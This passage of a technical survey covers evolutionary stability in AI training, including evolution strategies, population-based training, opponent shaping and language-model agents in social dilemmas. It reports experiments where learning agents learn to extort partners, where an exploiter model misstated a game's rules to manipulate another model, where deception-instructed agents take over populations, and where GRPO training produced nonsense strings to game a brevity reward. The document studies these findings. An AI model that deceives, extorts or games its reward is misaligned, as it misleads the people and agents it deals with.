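A shared network also cannot undergo evolutionary branching, because it cannot become two types. It can therefore stay at a strategy where a biological population would split. This means that training can settle on a behaviour without that behaviour being an ESS.

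Sharing weights removes one obstacle to cooperation. A lone reciprocator among defectors fails because it has nobody to cooperate with. If an update turned the shared network into a reciprocator, every agent would become one at once, so there would be no invasion threshold. But plain self-play would not produce that update, because it computes the gradient as if the opponent will keep defecting.

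### Several parameters at a time

With a single parameter, the size of the mutations affects only the speed of evolution. With several, it can determine whether a population reaches the ESS at all. Day and Taylor, in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games* (2003), write the change in a population's average strategy as

rate of change = G × (selection gradient)

where the gradient has one entry per parameter. G is a table of variances and covariances: it records how much each parameter varies in the population and which parameters vary together. The equation is exact when fitness is linear in an agent's own traits and approximate otherwise. Day and Taylor show that the replicator equation is a special case, in which the covariances follow from the fact that the shares of all strategies must add up to one.

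Take another invented reporting game. Each agent has a level of exaggeration p and a level of checking q, both measured from their values at an honest ESS. In a population with averages P and Q, an agent earns

p(2P − 4Q) + 2qP − ½p² − q²

Exaggeration and checking both have higher payoffs when others exaggerate, and exaggeration has a lower payoff when others check. When P and Q are zero, a mutant's payoff is −½p² − q², so any deviation lowers its payoff and the honest strategy is evolutionarily stable.

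The selection gradient is P − 4Q for exaggeration and 2P − 2Q for checking. If exaggeration rises slightly, selection at first favours still more exaggeration, but it also favours more checking, which then makes exaggeration unprofitable. The population circles the ESS, and whether it spirals inwards depends on how quickly checking responds. The exact condition for reaching the ESS is

(variance of exaggeration) < 2 × (variance of checking) + 2 × (covariance)

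| Variance of exaggeration | Variance of checking | Covariance | Nearby populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | spiral in to honesty |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | spiral away |
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | spiral away |

All three cases have identical payoffs. In the second, checking varies too little to keep up with exaggeration. In the third, mutations that increase exaggeration usually also reduce checking.

The way an optimiser scales its steps has the same effect as the variances. Plain gradient learning uses the same learning rate for both parameters, as in the first row, and reaches the ESS if that rate is below 1/6. At higher rates it overshoots and spirals outwards. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, which can speed up one parameter relative to another. In the mutation procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, giving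 each weight its own mutation size multiplies that weight's part of the gradient by the square of the size.

Covariances are harder to control. The same weights in a neural network influence many behaviours, so even independent noise on every weight can make two behaviours change together. A developer who knows the payoffs and the optimiser's settings may still not know how exaggeration and checking vary together.

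No fixed pattern of variances and covariances can drive a population away from an ESS if the selection gradient in every nearby population points more towards the ESS than away from it. Day and Taylor prove that an ESS always meets this condition when payoffs are linear in an agent's own probabilities, as they are in Hawk–Dove. The reporting game does not meet it, because when exaggeration increases but checking does not, the gradient points away from honesty.

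### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to a whole network and learn from the resulting scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used one in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to train all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different noise to each, and scores them. It then averages the 30 noise patterns, giving positive weight to those whose copies scored above average and negative weight to the rest, and adds a fraction of the result to the original model.

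The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
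| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In a second test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers. Training with GRPO sometimes taught it to output short strings of nonsense symbols unless they penalised it strongly enough for drifting from the original model. Training with ES did not, even without a penalty. They think this is because ES improves the average score of many perturbed copies of the model, and a trick that works only for one exact set of weights does little for that average. They have not tested this directly.

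ES discards all 30 perturbed copies after each round and keeps one model. No copy has descendants, so the copies are not a population in the biological sense, and the argument about shared weights applies in full. In these experiments, each copy's score also did not depend on the other copies, so there was no game in which a strategy could be an ESS.

If a developer did use ES in a game and scored each perturbed copy against the current model, the average update would follow the gradient of the payoff averaged over the noise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows how this averaging changes the gradient. If the score is a cubic function of the weights, averaging adds a term proportional to σ² and to the third derivatives, but if the score is quadratic, it adds nothing. The dishonesty game is quadratic in an agent's own dishonesty, so ES with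 any amount of noise that stays within the allowed range would on average move in the same direction as self-play.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved what happens to the ES update as models grow. Random noise of size σ on each of d weights moves a model a total distance of about σ√d. If σ shrinks fast enough for this distance to approach zero, the ES update becomes the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, the update can grow without bound.

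EGGROLL builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, which makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. In one experiment, it was used to train a language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers, with populations of up to 1,048,576. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) found that the thinnest possible matrices lose almost none of the accuracy of full noise when the weight matrices are wide. For a given amount of noise, a million perturbed copies estimate the same average direction as 30 do, but more accurately.

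Small ES populations produce a lot of drift. Thirty random patterns can't pick out one direction among billions, so nearly all of each update has no first-order effect on the score. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that ES moved a model's weights about 1,000 times further than GRPO did in the same number of updates, and that the model got steadily worse at a task it could already do. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that drift caused this decline. Models in its experiments kept most of their other abilities with suitable training settings, which suggests that overfitting on small training sets caused the earlier losses.

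The dispute matters for honesty because this drift resembles the neutral change that replaces tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperators. If a model's honesty doesn't affect its current score, training does nothing to preserve that honesty. The 2026 results suggest that the weights can drift far without destroying such a trait, but neither paper measured honesty.

### Language models as a source of mutations

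A language model that rewrites code can make much larger changes than noise can, and it can choose them for a reason. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyEvolve*, used this to evolve Python programs for competitive games such as sumo wrestling between simulated robots. Their system keeps a pool of successful programs, which at the start contains only one that acts at random. Once the pool has filled up, each round works as follows:

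1. A language model reads the three programs with the highest Elo ratings and writes a new one.
2. The new program plays opponents from the pool, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen.
3. A language model examines the matches, explains why the program lost, and suggests changes.
4. The program is rewritten and tested again until it wins more than 60% of its matches, and then it joins the pool.

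The language model aims these mutations at a weakness it has identified and can change several parts of a strategy at once, so they are neither random nor small. Lv and colleagues note that a rewrite can make a program worse, because the match data are limited or because the model invents things. Language models may also favour some behaviours over others when they rewrite, which would act like a mutation bias.

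The 60% rule suits zero-sum games but, like a league that counts wins, it would shut out tit-for-tat, which never outscores its opponent.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both from 2025, also use language models to rewrite code. AlphaEvolve evolves programs that automatic tests can score, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that modify themselves and then attempt programming tasks. Their results show that this kind of mutation can find better programs, but not whether it can reach an ESS, because a candidate's score in these systems does not depend on what the other candidates do.

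The source of mutations also affects how long a strategy lasts. Bovier calls a population stable if every trait that a single mutation can produce would decline in it. By that standard, a population that is stable when mutations are small noise can be unstable when a language model rewrites the code, because rewriting can produce more alternatives in a single mutation.

### When a large jump helps

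A large mutation can reach an ESS that small steps miss, but only if the ESS can invade the residents it lands among. Near an unreachable ESS it never can. Farther away it sometimes can, as one more invented game shows. Agents exaggerate by an amount between 0 and 1, and an agent at u that meets a partner at v scores

(3v − 1)u² + (3v − 6v²)u

A mutant with exaggeration level u scores −u² against honest partners, so full honesty is an ESS. When residents exaggerate at level v, the selection gradient is v, so small steps always lead to more exaggeration. Residents score v²(2 − 3v) against each other, while a fully honest agent scores 0 against anyone. A lone honest agent therefore dies out among moderate exaggerators (v below 2/3), who score above 0, and spreads among extreme ones (v above 2/3), who score below 0.

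In a population at the maximum of 1, residents score −1. A mutant with a small improvement, to 0.9, scores −1.08 and disappears, but a fully honest mutant scores 0 and takes over the whole population.

The jump must land exactly on honesty. A mutant with exaggeration 0.1 also displaces the extreme exaggerators, but small steps then carry the population back up, and an honest mutant cannot stop this until exaggeration passes 2/3 again. Adding noise to the weights will usually produce a mutant that is close to honest but seldom one that is exactly honest. Rewriting the code can produce an exactly honest mutant, for example by deleting the line that inflates the reports.

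In other games, no mutation in a single agent succeeds, however large. In the dishonesty game with k = 3, a fully honest agent scores worse than the residents, whatever their level of dishonesty. A lone tit-for-tat agent among defectors also fails, because it needs partners that cooperate.

| Source of change | What it changes | Direction | Usual size | Agents changed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
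| Biological mutation | genes | random | mostly small | one |
| Gradient step | weights | selection gradient, in plain self-play | small | every agent that shares the weights |
| Random noise, keeping the best copies | weights | random, but selection gradient on average if small | set by the developer | one |
| Evolution strategies | weights | gradient of the smoothed payoff, on average | small to moderate | every agent that shares the weights |
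| PBT perturbation | training settings | random | 20% up or down in the original experiments | one |
| Rewriting by a language model | code or prompt | aimed at a diagnosed weakness | small to very large | one, or every agent that runs the code |

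## Whether trained populations reach cooperation

In social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices leave everybody worse off, agents that each learn to raise their own score usually learn to defect. Researchers have trained cooperative agents in many experiments, but nearly always by changing how they scored, matched or updated the agents.

Agents that cooperate at the end of training have not necessarily reached an ESS. Establishing that requires testing their policy against new invaders. It also matters how many starting points lead to the policy and whether it survives further training. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent should cooperate with like-minded strangers and withstand those that try to exploit it. Most experiments test only some of these properties.

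### PBT in two games about shared resources

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) ran the closest test of population-based training in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, training 50 agents and drawing five for each episode. In the game Cleanup, agents earn a point for every apple they pick, but no apples grow unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so picking fast benefits each agent individually but ruins the orchard for all five.

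Each agent learned by gradient steps, and PBT copied agents according to their average scores. In some conditions the agents had a *reward network*, a very small neural network that turned the recent earnings of all five players into an extra reward. This reward affected what an agent learned but did not count towards its fitness. PBT copied and mutated the reward networks too, so selection could in principle produce agents that learn to help others.

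Wang and colleagues also varied how they matched agents. Under assortative matching, they ranked agents by recent cooperativeness (in Cleanup, by time spent cleaning) and grouped agents of similar rank.

| Reward network | Matching | Group score in Cleanup | Group score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | 0 | 400 |
| None | assortative | same | same |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's score | random | no better | moderately better |
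| One per agent, selected on that agent's score | assortative | high | high |
| One for all five players, selected on the group's total | random | high | high |

The group scores 400 in Harvest when everybody picks as fast as possible. PBT alone therefore produced no cooperation in either game.

Assortative matching alone didn't help either, probably because gradient learning between copies kept making every agent more selfish, which left few cooperators to match with one another. The reward networks could change the direction of that learning, but under random matching, selection favoured networks that made agents selfish.

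An invented example shows why selecting on the group's total changes this. Suppose a reward network makes its agent clean. The agent loses 1 point by cleaning but produces apples worth 3 points, which the five players share equally. A lone cleaner gets 0.6 back and ends up with −0.4, while each of the other four gets 0.6. If each agent has its own network and PBT selects on individual scores, the cleaning network disappears. If all five players use the same network in an episode and PBT selects on the group's total, the cleaning network scores 10 and a selfish network scores 0. The cleaning network then has no invasion threshold, because a single copy makes all five players clean.

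Wang and colleagues still copied the agents' policy networks by individual score, so a policy that cleaned less than its partners had an advantage in being copied. Gradient learning from the shared reward evidently outweighed that advantage.

They report neither a test against invaders nor the number of independent runs. The error bands in their graphs show differences between agents in a population, not between repeated experiments. Cooperation lasted until the end of training while copying and mutation continued, but the shared-network scheme ruled out the most dangerous mutant, an agent with its own selfish reward network among four partners that share a cooperative one. In the example above, this mutant would earn 2.4 points, while agents in a fully cooperative group earn 2, so the cooperation that the shared network produces is not an ESS of the underlying game.

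### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

In *opponent shaping*, each agent keeps its own selfish objective but takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, with a method called LOLA.

Let V¹(θ¹, θ²) be the first agent's expected return when the two agents have parameters θ¹ and θ², and V² the second agent's. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return as if the other agent's parameters were fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the gradient step that its partner is about to take. To first order, its update is

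change in θ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's parameters, and δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The first term is naive learning. The second term multiplies how much the partner's parameters affect the agent's return by how much the agent influences the partner's next step.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain why this leads to reciprocity. For agents that respond only to their partner's last move, r is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates minus the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. Each extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and, on average, raises it by b times its partner's r. A naive learner therefore becomes more cooperative if its partner's r is above c/b, which is one third in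 the donation game used earlier, and less cooperative if it is below. The naive learner does not account for how its own r affects what its partner learns. LOLA's second term includes this effect, so it usually favours more reciprocity. Once both agents have an r above one third, the first term favours cooperation as well.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. They also paired different learning rules, including a second-order LOLA that expects its partner to use LOLA:

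| Return to the row learner | against naive | against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA has the highest return in both columns. If a developer copied learning rules according to these returns, a lone LOLA learner would spread among naive ones because it changes its partner's behavior, whereas a lone tit-for-tat agent cannot spread among defectors. A population of LOLA learners would also resist both alternatives. This makes LOLA stable among these three learning rules, but not among all possible policies. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary could exploit it by searching more widely than gradient methods do.

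LOLA also needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them based on its behaviour. In the Coin Game, picking up a coin of the other agent's colour takes 2 points from that agent. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents using estimated parameters.

*COLA* (2022) points out that further training can also move LOLA learners away from stable points where naive learners would stay. Each learner is updated as if it could shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped itself. *LOQA* (2024) describes two later methods that address some of these faults. One blends LOLA with a more stable update, and the other drops the assumption of a naive partner.

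### Cooperation that starts with extortion

Shaping a partner's learning does not always make agents cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learn from a long series of episodes while their partners keep updating. Against naive learners, these "learning-aware" agents learned extortion, pushing their partners to cooperate while cooperating less themselves and taking most of the gains.

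When two extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both eventually cooperated. Cooperation also emerged in pools that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, even when the agents began by always defecting. Pools of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues ran these comparisons with 32 random seeds.

The naive learners change which policies are stable. Unconditional defection gains nothing from a naive learner, but an agent that shapes the learner can gain from doing so, so mutual defection is no longer a Nash equilibrium in the mixed pool. In a pool of only learning-aware agents, no agent sees another learn, so the gradient carries no information about how defection affects a partner's later behaviour.

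PBT might not preserve this mixture. Naive learners earn less than the agents that extort them, so PBT would tend to overwrite them. That may be harmless if it happens late enough, since the two extortionists no longer needed naive learners once they had learned to extort. The naive learners would then be needed only temporarily, as tit-for-tat was in the evolutionary models.

The same analysis explains why LOLA fails when it looks too many steps ahead. With a few look-ahead steps, a LOLA agent simulates a partner close to the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent. With 20 steps, the simulated partner has learned so much that it behaves like a naive learner. Both agents then learn to extort and do badly.

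Meulemans and colleagues also trained neural networks that did not know which kind of partner they faced. Over five seeds, the learning-aware networks again cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners. In a two-player version of Cleanup, they received more reward than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less. Meulemans and colleagues did not train a new exploiter against the finished cooperators in these experiments.

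*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) got a similar result without naive learners. The agents played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds, half of them against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They had to work out what kind of partner they had from the moves alone. In runs with ten seeds and two learning algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or revealed the partner's identity, the agents learned to defect.

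These agents cooperated even though half of all matches were against random strategies, whereas Tkadlec and colleagues found that too many random mutants destroy cooperation. Cooperation probably survived here because the agents can identify a partner during the match, so they can defect against a random strategy and still cooperate with another learner.

Adapting within a match also makes an agent exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had trained only against random strategies, then trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. They did not report the same test for the agents that had learned to cooperate in the mixed pool. That test would show whether the cooperation can resist invasion.

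### Language models in social dilemmas

Training can lead language models to defect, even though they start out with some disposition to cooperate, acquired from human text and earlier training. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using five seeds. When both models learned independently, they ended in mutual defection. When one learned from its total return over several of its partner's updates, it steered the partner into play that it could exploit.

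Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested models from several families in three games. All of them became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their payoffs all started above the greedy level and fell to it during training, so the models lost whatever cooperation they began with.

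Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a shaping method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t with

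A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, γ discounts events that are further apart in time, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well so far, the sum in brackets is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. Training reinforces actions that hurt the partner if the agent has done badly, so the rule is close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues derived it from the assumption that partners favour actions with higher expected returns.

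The extra term provably vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from a cooperative equilibrium once they reach it. It also does not push them out of mutual defection, so the method depends on starting the population somewhere other than unconditional defection.

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players exchange messages and then each propose how many coins to take. In each round, one player values the coins at 10 each and the other at 1, and each sees only its own half of the information that determines who values them more. Both do best over time by reporting truthfully and giving the coins to whoever values them more. The table shows average payoffs over eight seeds. "Greedy" models were trained on their own reward, and "cooperators" on the sum of both players' rewards.

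| Payoff to the row player | against Advantage Alignment | against greedy | against cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 44.9 |
| Greedy | 30.0 | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Cooperator | 37.1 | 17.5 | 49.9 |

On these averages, Advantage Alignment passes the ESS test. It earns more against itself than either alternative earns against it, so neither can invade. Because cooperators are among those that earn less, they can't replace it through drift, as unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat. A population of cooperators is not stable, since a greedy model earns slightly more against them than they earn from one another.

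Greedy play is also stable. A lone Advantage Alignment model among greedy models earns 26.2, while the greedy models earn 27.5. Selection favours Advantage Alignment only once it makes up about 10% of the population. This threshold is low, but PBT that started from greedy models would still remove the first Advantage Alignment model unless noise in the scores kept it in.

Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages, and two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3, where all three runs began to produce malformed text after about 400 training steps. Piche and colleagues had used the Qwen settings for Olmo 3 without adjusting them.

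Their test against new invaders is stronger than a comparison with ready-made opponents. They froze the Advantage Alignment models and trained new models to earn as much as possible against them. Across eight seeds, the new models learned to cooperate. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new model learned to exploit it within about 50 training steps. The exploiter sometimes misstated the rules of the game to persuade GPT-OSS-120B to ask for fewer coins.

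Because the residents were frozen, we can't tell whether they would still reciprocate if they kept learning only from their own reward. Under Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, a selfish learner continues to cooperate as long as its partner reciprocates strongly enough. But when everyone cooperates, retaliation almost never happens, so training does little to preserve it.

It is also unclear how easily others can reproduce Advantage Alignment. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked existing methods on small networks before comparing them, and left out Advantage Alignment because it did not pass. Duque and colleagues had reported tit-for-tat-like play over ten seeds. They had also reported a score of 1.63 in a seven-player harvesting game with two exploiters, where the best alternative scored 0.94. The 1.63 is from the best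 of ten seeds, so it doesn't show how often training reaches that score.

### A learning rule found by training

Lee and colleagues trained a network, DUOS, to learn the shaping rule. DUOS takes an agent's own matches as input and determines how to change the agent's policy. It doesn't need the partner's parameters, policy or rewards. They trained it to maximise the agent's return over 100 successive matches, starting the agent from a random policy each time.

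In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents using the finished rule both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. Agents with rules from different training runs cooperated with each other similarly. Against a naive learner, DUOS instead became an extortionist. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore influences the naive learner through how it keeps changing its policy, so any claim about stability has to be about the learning rule, not a single policy.

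DUOS had the highest average score in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament even though it lost six of its eight pairings. A league that selected strategies by their number of wins would have discarded DUOS, and it would also discard tit-for-tat.

Lee and colleagues also trained exploiters against the rule, added them to its training partners and repeated this six times. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, this reduced an exploiter's potential gain from 0.376 to 0.144. But in the Coin Game, the rule did not learn shaping and behaved like an ordinary selfish learner.

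When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of their two returns. This affects how to interpret the cooperation, because averaging rewards mutual cooperation directly, as in the earlier calculation for self-play with a joint score.

### Selfish learners that differ in speed

Wolfe and Plotkin obtained cooperation without giving agents foresight or a shared reward. They simulated 2,500 agents that each played repeated donation games with all the others and followed the gradient of their own average payoff. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, and initial strategies were random.

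When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it reached a generous tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. In both cases agents quickly stopped forgiving, because the random starting population did not reciprocate enough for cooperation to earn more than defection. With varied rates, some slow learners that had started out strongly reciprocal were still reciprocating at this point. The other agents earned more by cooperating with them than by defecting, so they became reciprocators too.

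The final strategy is not an ESS. Its r equals c/b, so any mutant, even an unconditional defector, earns what the residents earn against it. When payoffs tie like this, an ESS must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. A generous resident fails this test against defectors, because it loses by playing them while they earn 0 from one another. Defectors could therefore spread if agents copied successful strategies. Wolfe and Plotkin instead model agents that learn, and prove that a population with varied learning rates can recover from a disturbance while one with uniform rates cannot. Cooperation can thus survive further training without meeting the ESS conditions.

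Differences between agents also matter when they can choose partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that partner selection promotes cooperation among policy-gradient learners, but that cooperation can emerge from a non-cooperative start only if the agents differ. Self-play with one shared network removes those differences.

### Selection or design?

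A sceptic can argue that the researchers' design choices, not selection, produced the cooperation in these experiments. The researchers' own controls support this. PBT without reward networks failed in both of Wang and colleagues' games. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero and kept everything else the same, all their runs became greedy. Weis and colleagues' agents defected once they trained only with each other. On this reading, the experiments confirm that selection on individual scores does not reach cooperation, and show that a designer can build a different process that does.

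The reply to the sceptic is that developers do design the training process. They can give five competitors the same reward network or add a term to their learning rule, which nature cannot do. The sceptic's point also applies less well to LOLA learners, which maximise only their own return, and to varied learning rates, which contain no information about cooperation.

How useful an addition is depends partly on who has to adopt it. A shared reward network requires control over every agent in the group, and Advantage Alignment requires access to the other agents' rewards, though only during training. A single developer can meet these conditions, but rival developers who train their agents separately may not. DUOS needs no such access once it is trained, so a developer could adopt it alone. But among naive learners, that developer's agent would extort the others, and cooperation would not emerge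 until other developers adopted something similar.

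## Selection among language-model agents

In the experiments above, training changed the agents' weights, but selection can also act on language-model agents whose weights stay fixed. A program can copy, rewrite or drop the agents' prompts and strategies, or replace one model with another. Companies do something similar when they keep a prompt that works, adapt it for the next agent and stop using a model that performs badly.

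### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor gives up as much as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can't repay a donor directly. But donors can reward generosity towards others, because each donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what the partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

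After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, then wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. All agents in a run used the same model.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. When donors could also spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's, Claude populations became even richer. Gemini populations became poorer because their agents punished recipients this way in 14% of encounters.

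Claude's five runs also differed from one another. Cooperation developed in three of them, where first-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54%, but not in the other two, where they averaged 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population that starts below some level of cooperation is bound to end in defection. That would be a threshold like the one for tit-for-tat, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if first-generation donations had no effect on the outcome, the two runs without cooperation would have the two lowest averages one time in ten.

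### Selection or biased rewriting

Claude's donations may have risen because generous agents became richer and survived, or because Claude makes strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them. In the second case, donations would rise even if the program picked the survivors at random.

The data fit both explanations. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes left the question open.

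*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a condition with rewriting but no selection. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In two simulated markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement.

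- In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500, so an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1.
- In the neutral condition, there were no payments. The program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewrites of randomly chosen prompts.

Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts received information about the payments, so they couldn't aim for higher profits. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition. A founding lineage is all the descendants of one of the original 20 agents.

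| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Final share of the largest founding lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, about half the rise in the accuracy market. With ten runs, the neutral rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that selection may not account for all of the improvement in the accuracy market. Subtracting the neutral rise wouldn't isolate the effect of selection, because the neutral condition replaced 2 agents per round and the accuracy market only 0.74, so neutral prompts were rewritten more. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, so selection contributed to the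 improvement.

The token market is a better-controlled comparison because it replaced almost exactly as many agents as the neutral condition. Rewriting alone seemed to make answers longer and more accurate. Selection for answers that used few tokens made them shorter and less accurate, so selection can overcome a bias in rewriting.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Across all agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. Covariance had a similar effect in the invented reporting game, where mutations that increased exaggeration also reduced checking.

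Each agent's earnings depended only on its own answers, so the experiment can't show whether a population would cross an invasion threshold. A neutral condition in the donor game would help separate the two explanations for Claude's rising donations.

### Which existing types would grow

Other researchers measure how much a few types of agent earn against one another, then use the replicator equation to calculate which types would spread.

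Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, did this for games in which each player submits a program that can read the opponent's code. The model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs under one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it as cooperatively as possible without deceiving the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps. Each pairing played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each side saw the other's previous program and rewrote its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing.

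In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture of the three types. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable populations, one entirely cooperative and one entirely deceptive, and which one emerged depended on the starting shares. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because programs similar to tit-for-tat are easy to write, whereas the Coin Game requires planning movements on a grid.

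Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with successive generations. In their main tournaments, the population of 24 began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that could end after any round. The program then multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of that type's relative score and rounded to whole agents. The table shows numbers in the fifth and last phase for the more advanced pair of models.

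| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Rest of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 7 of a program that infers its opponent's strategy, 12 others |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 of each classic strategy |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | 8 suspicious tit-for-tat |

When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat survived, and suspicious tit-for-tat also defects nearly all the time against opponents that rarely cooperate. Every cooperative type died out, and the tournament had no mutation that could bring one back.

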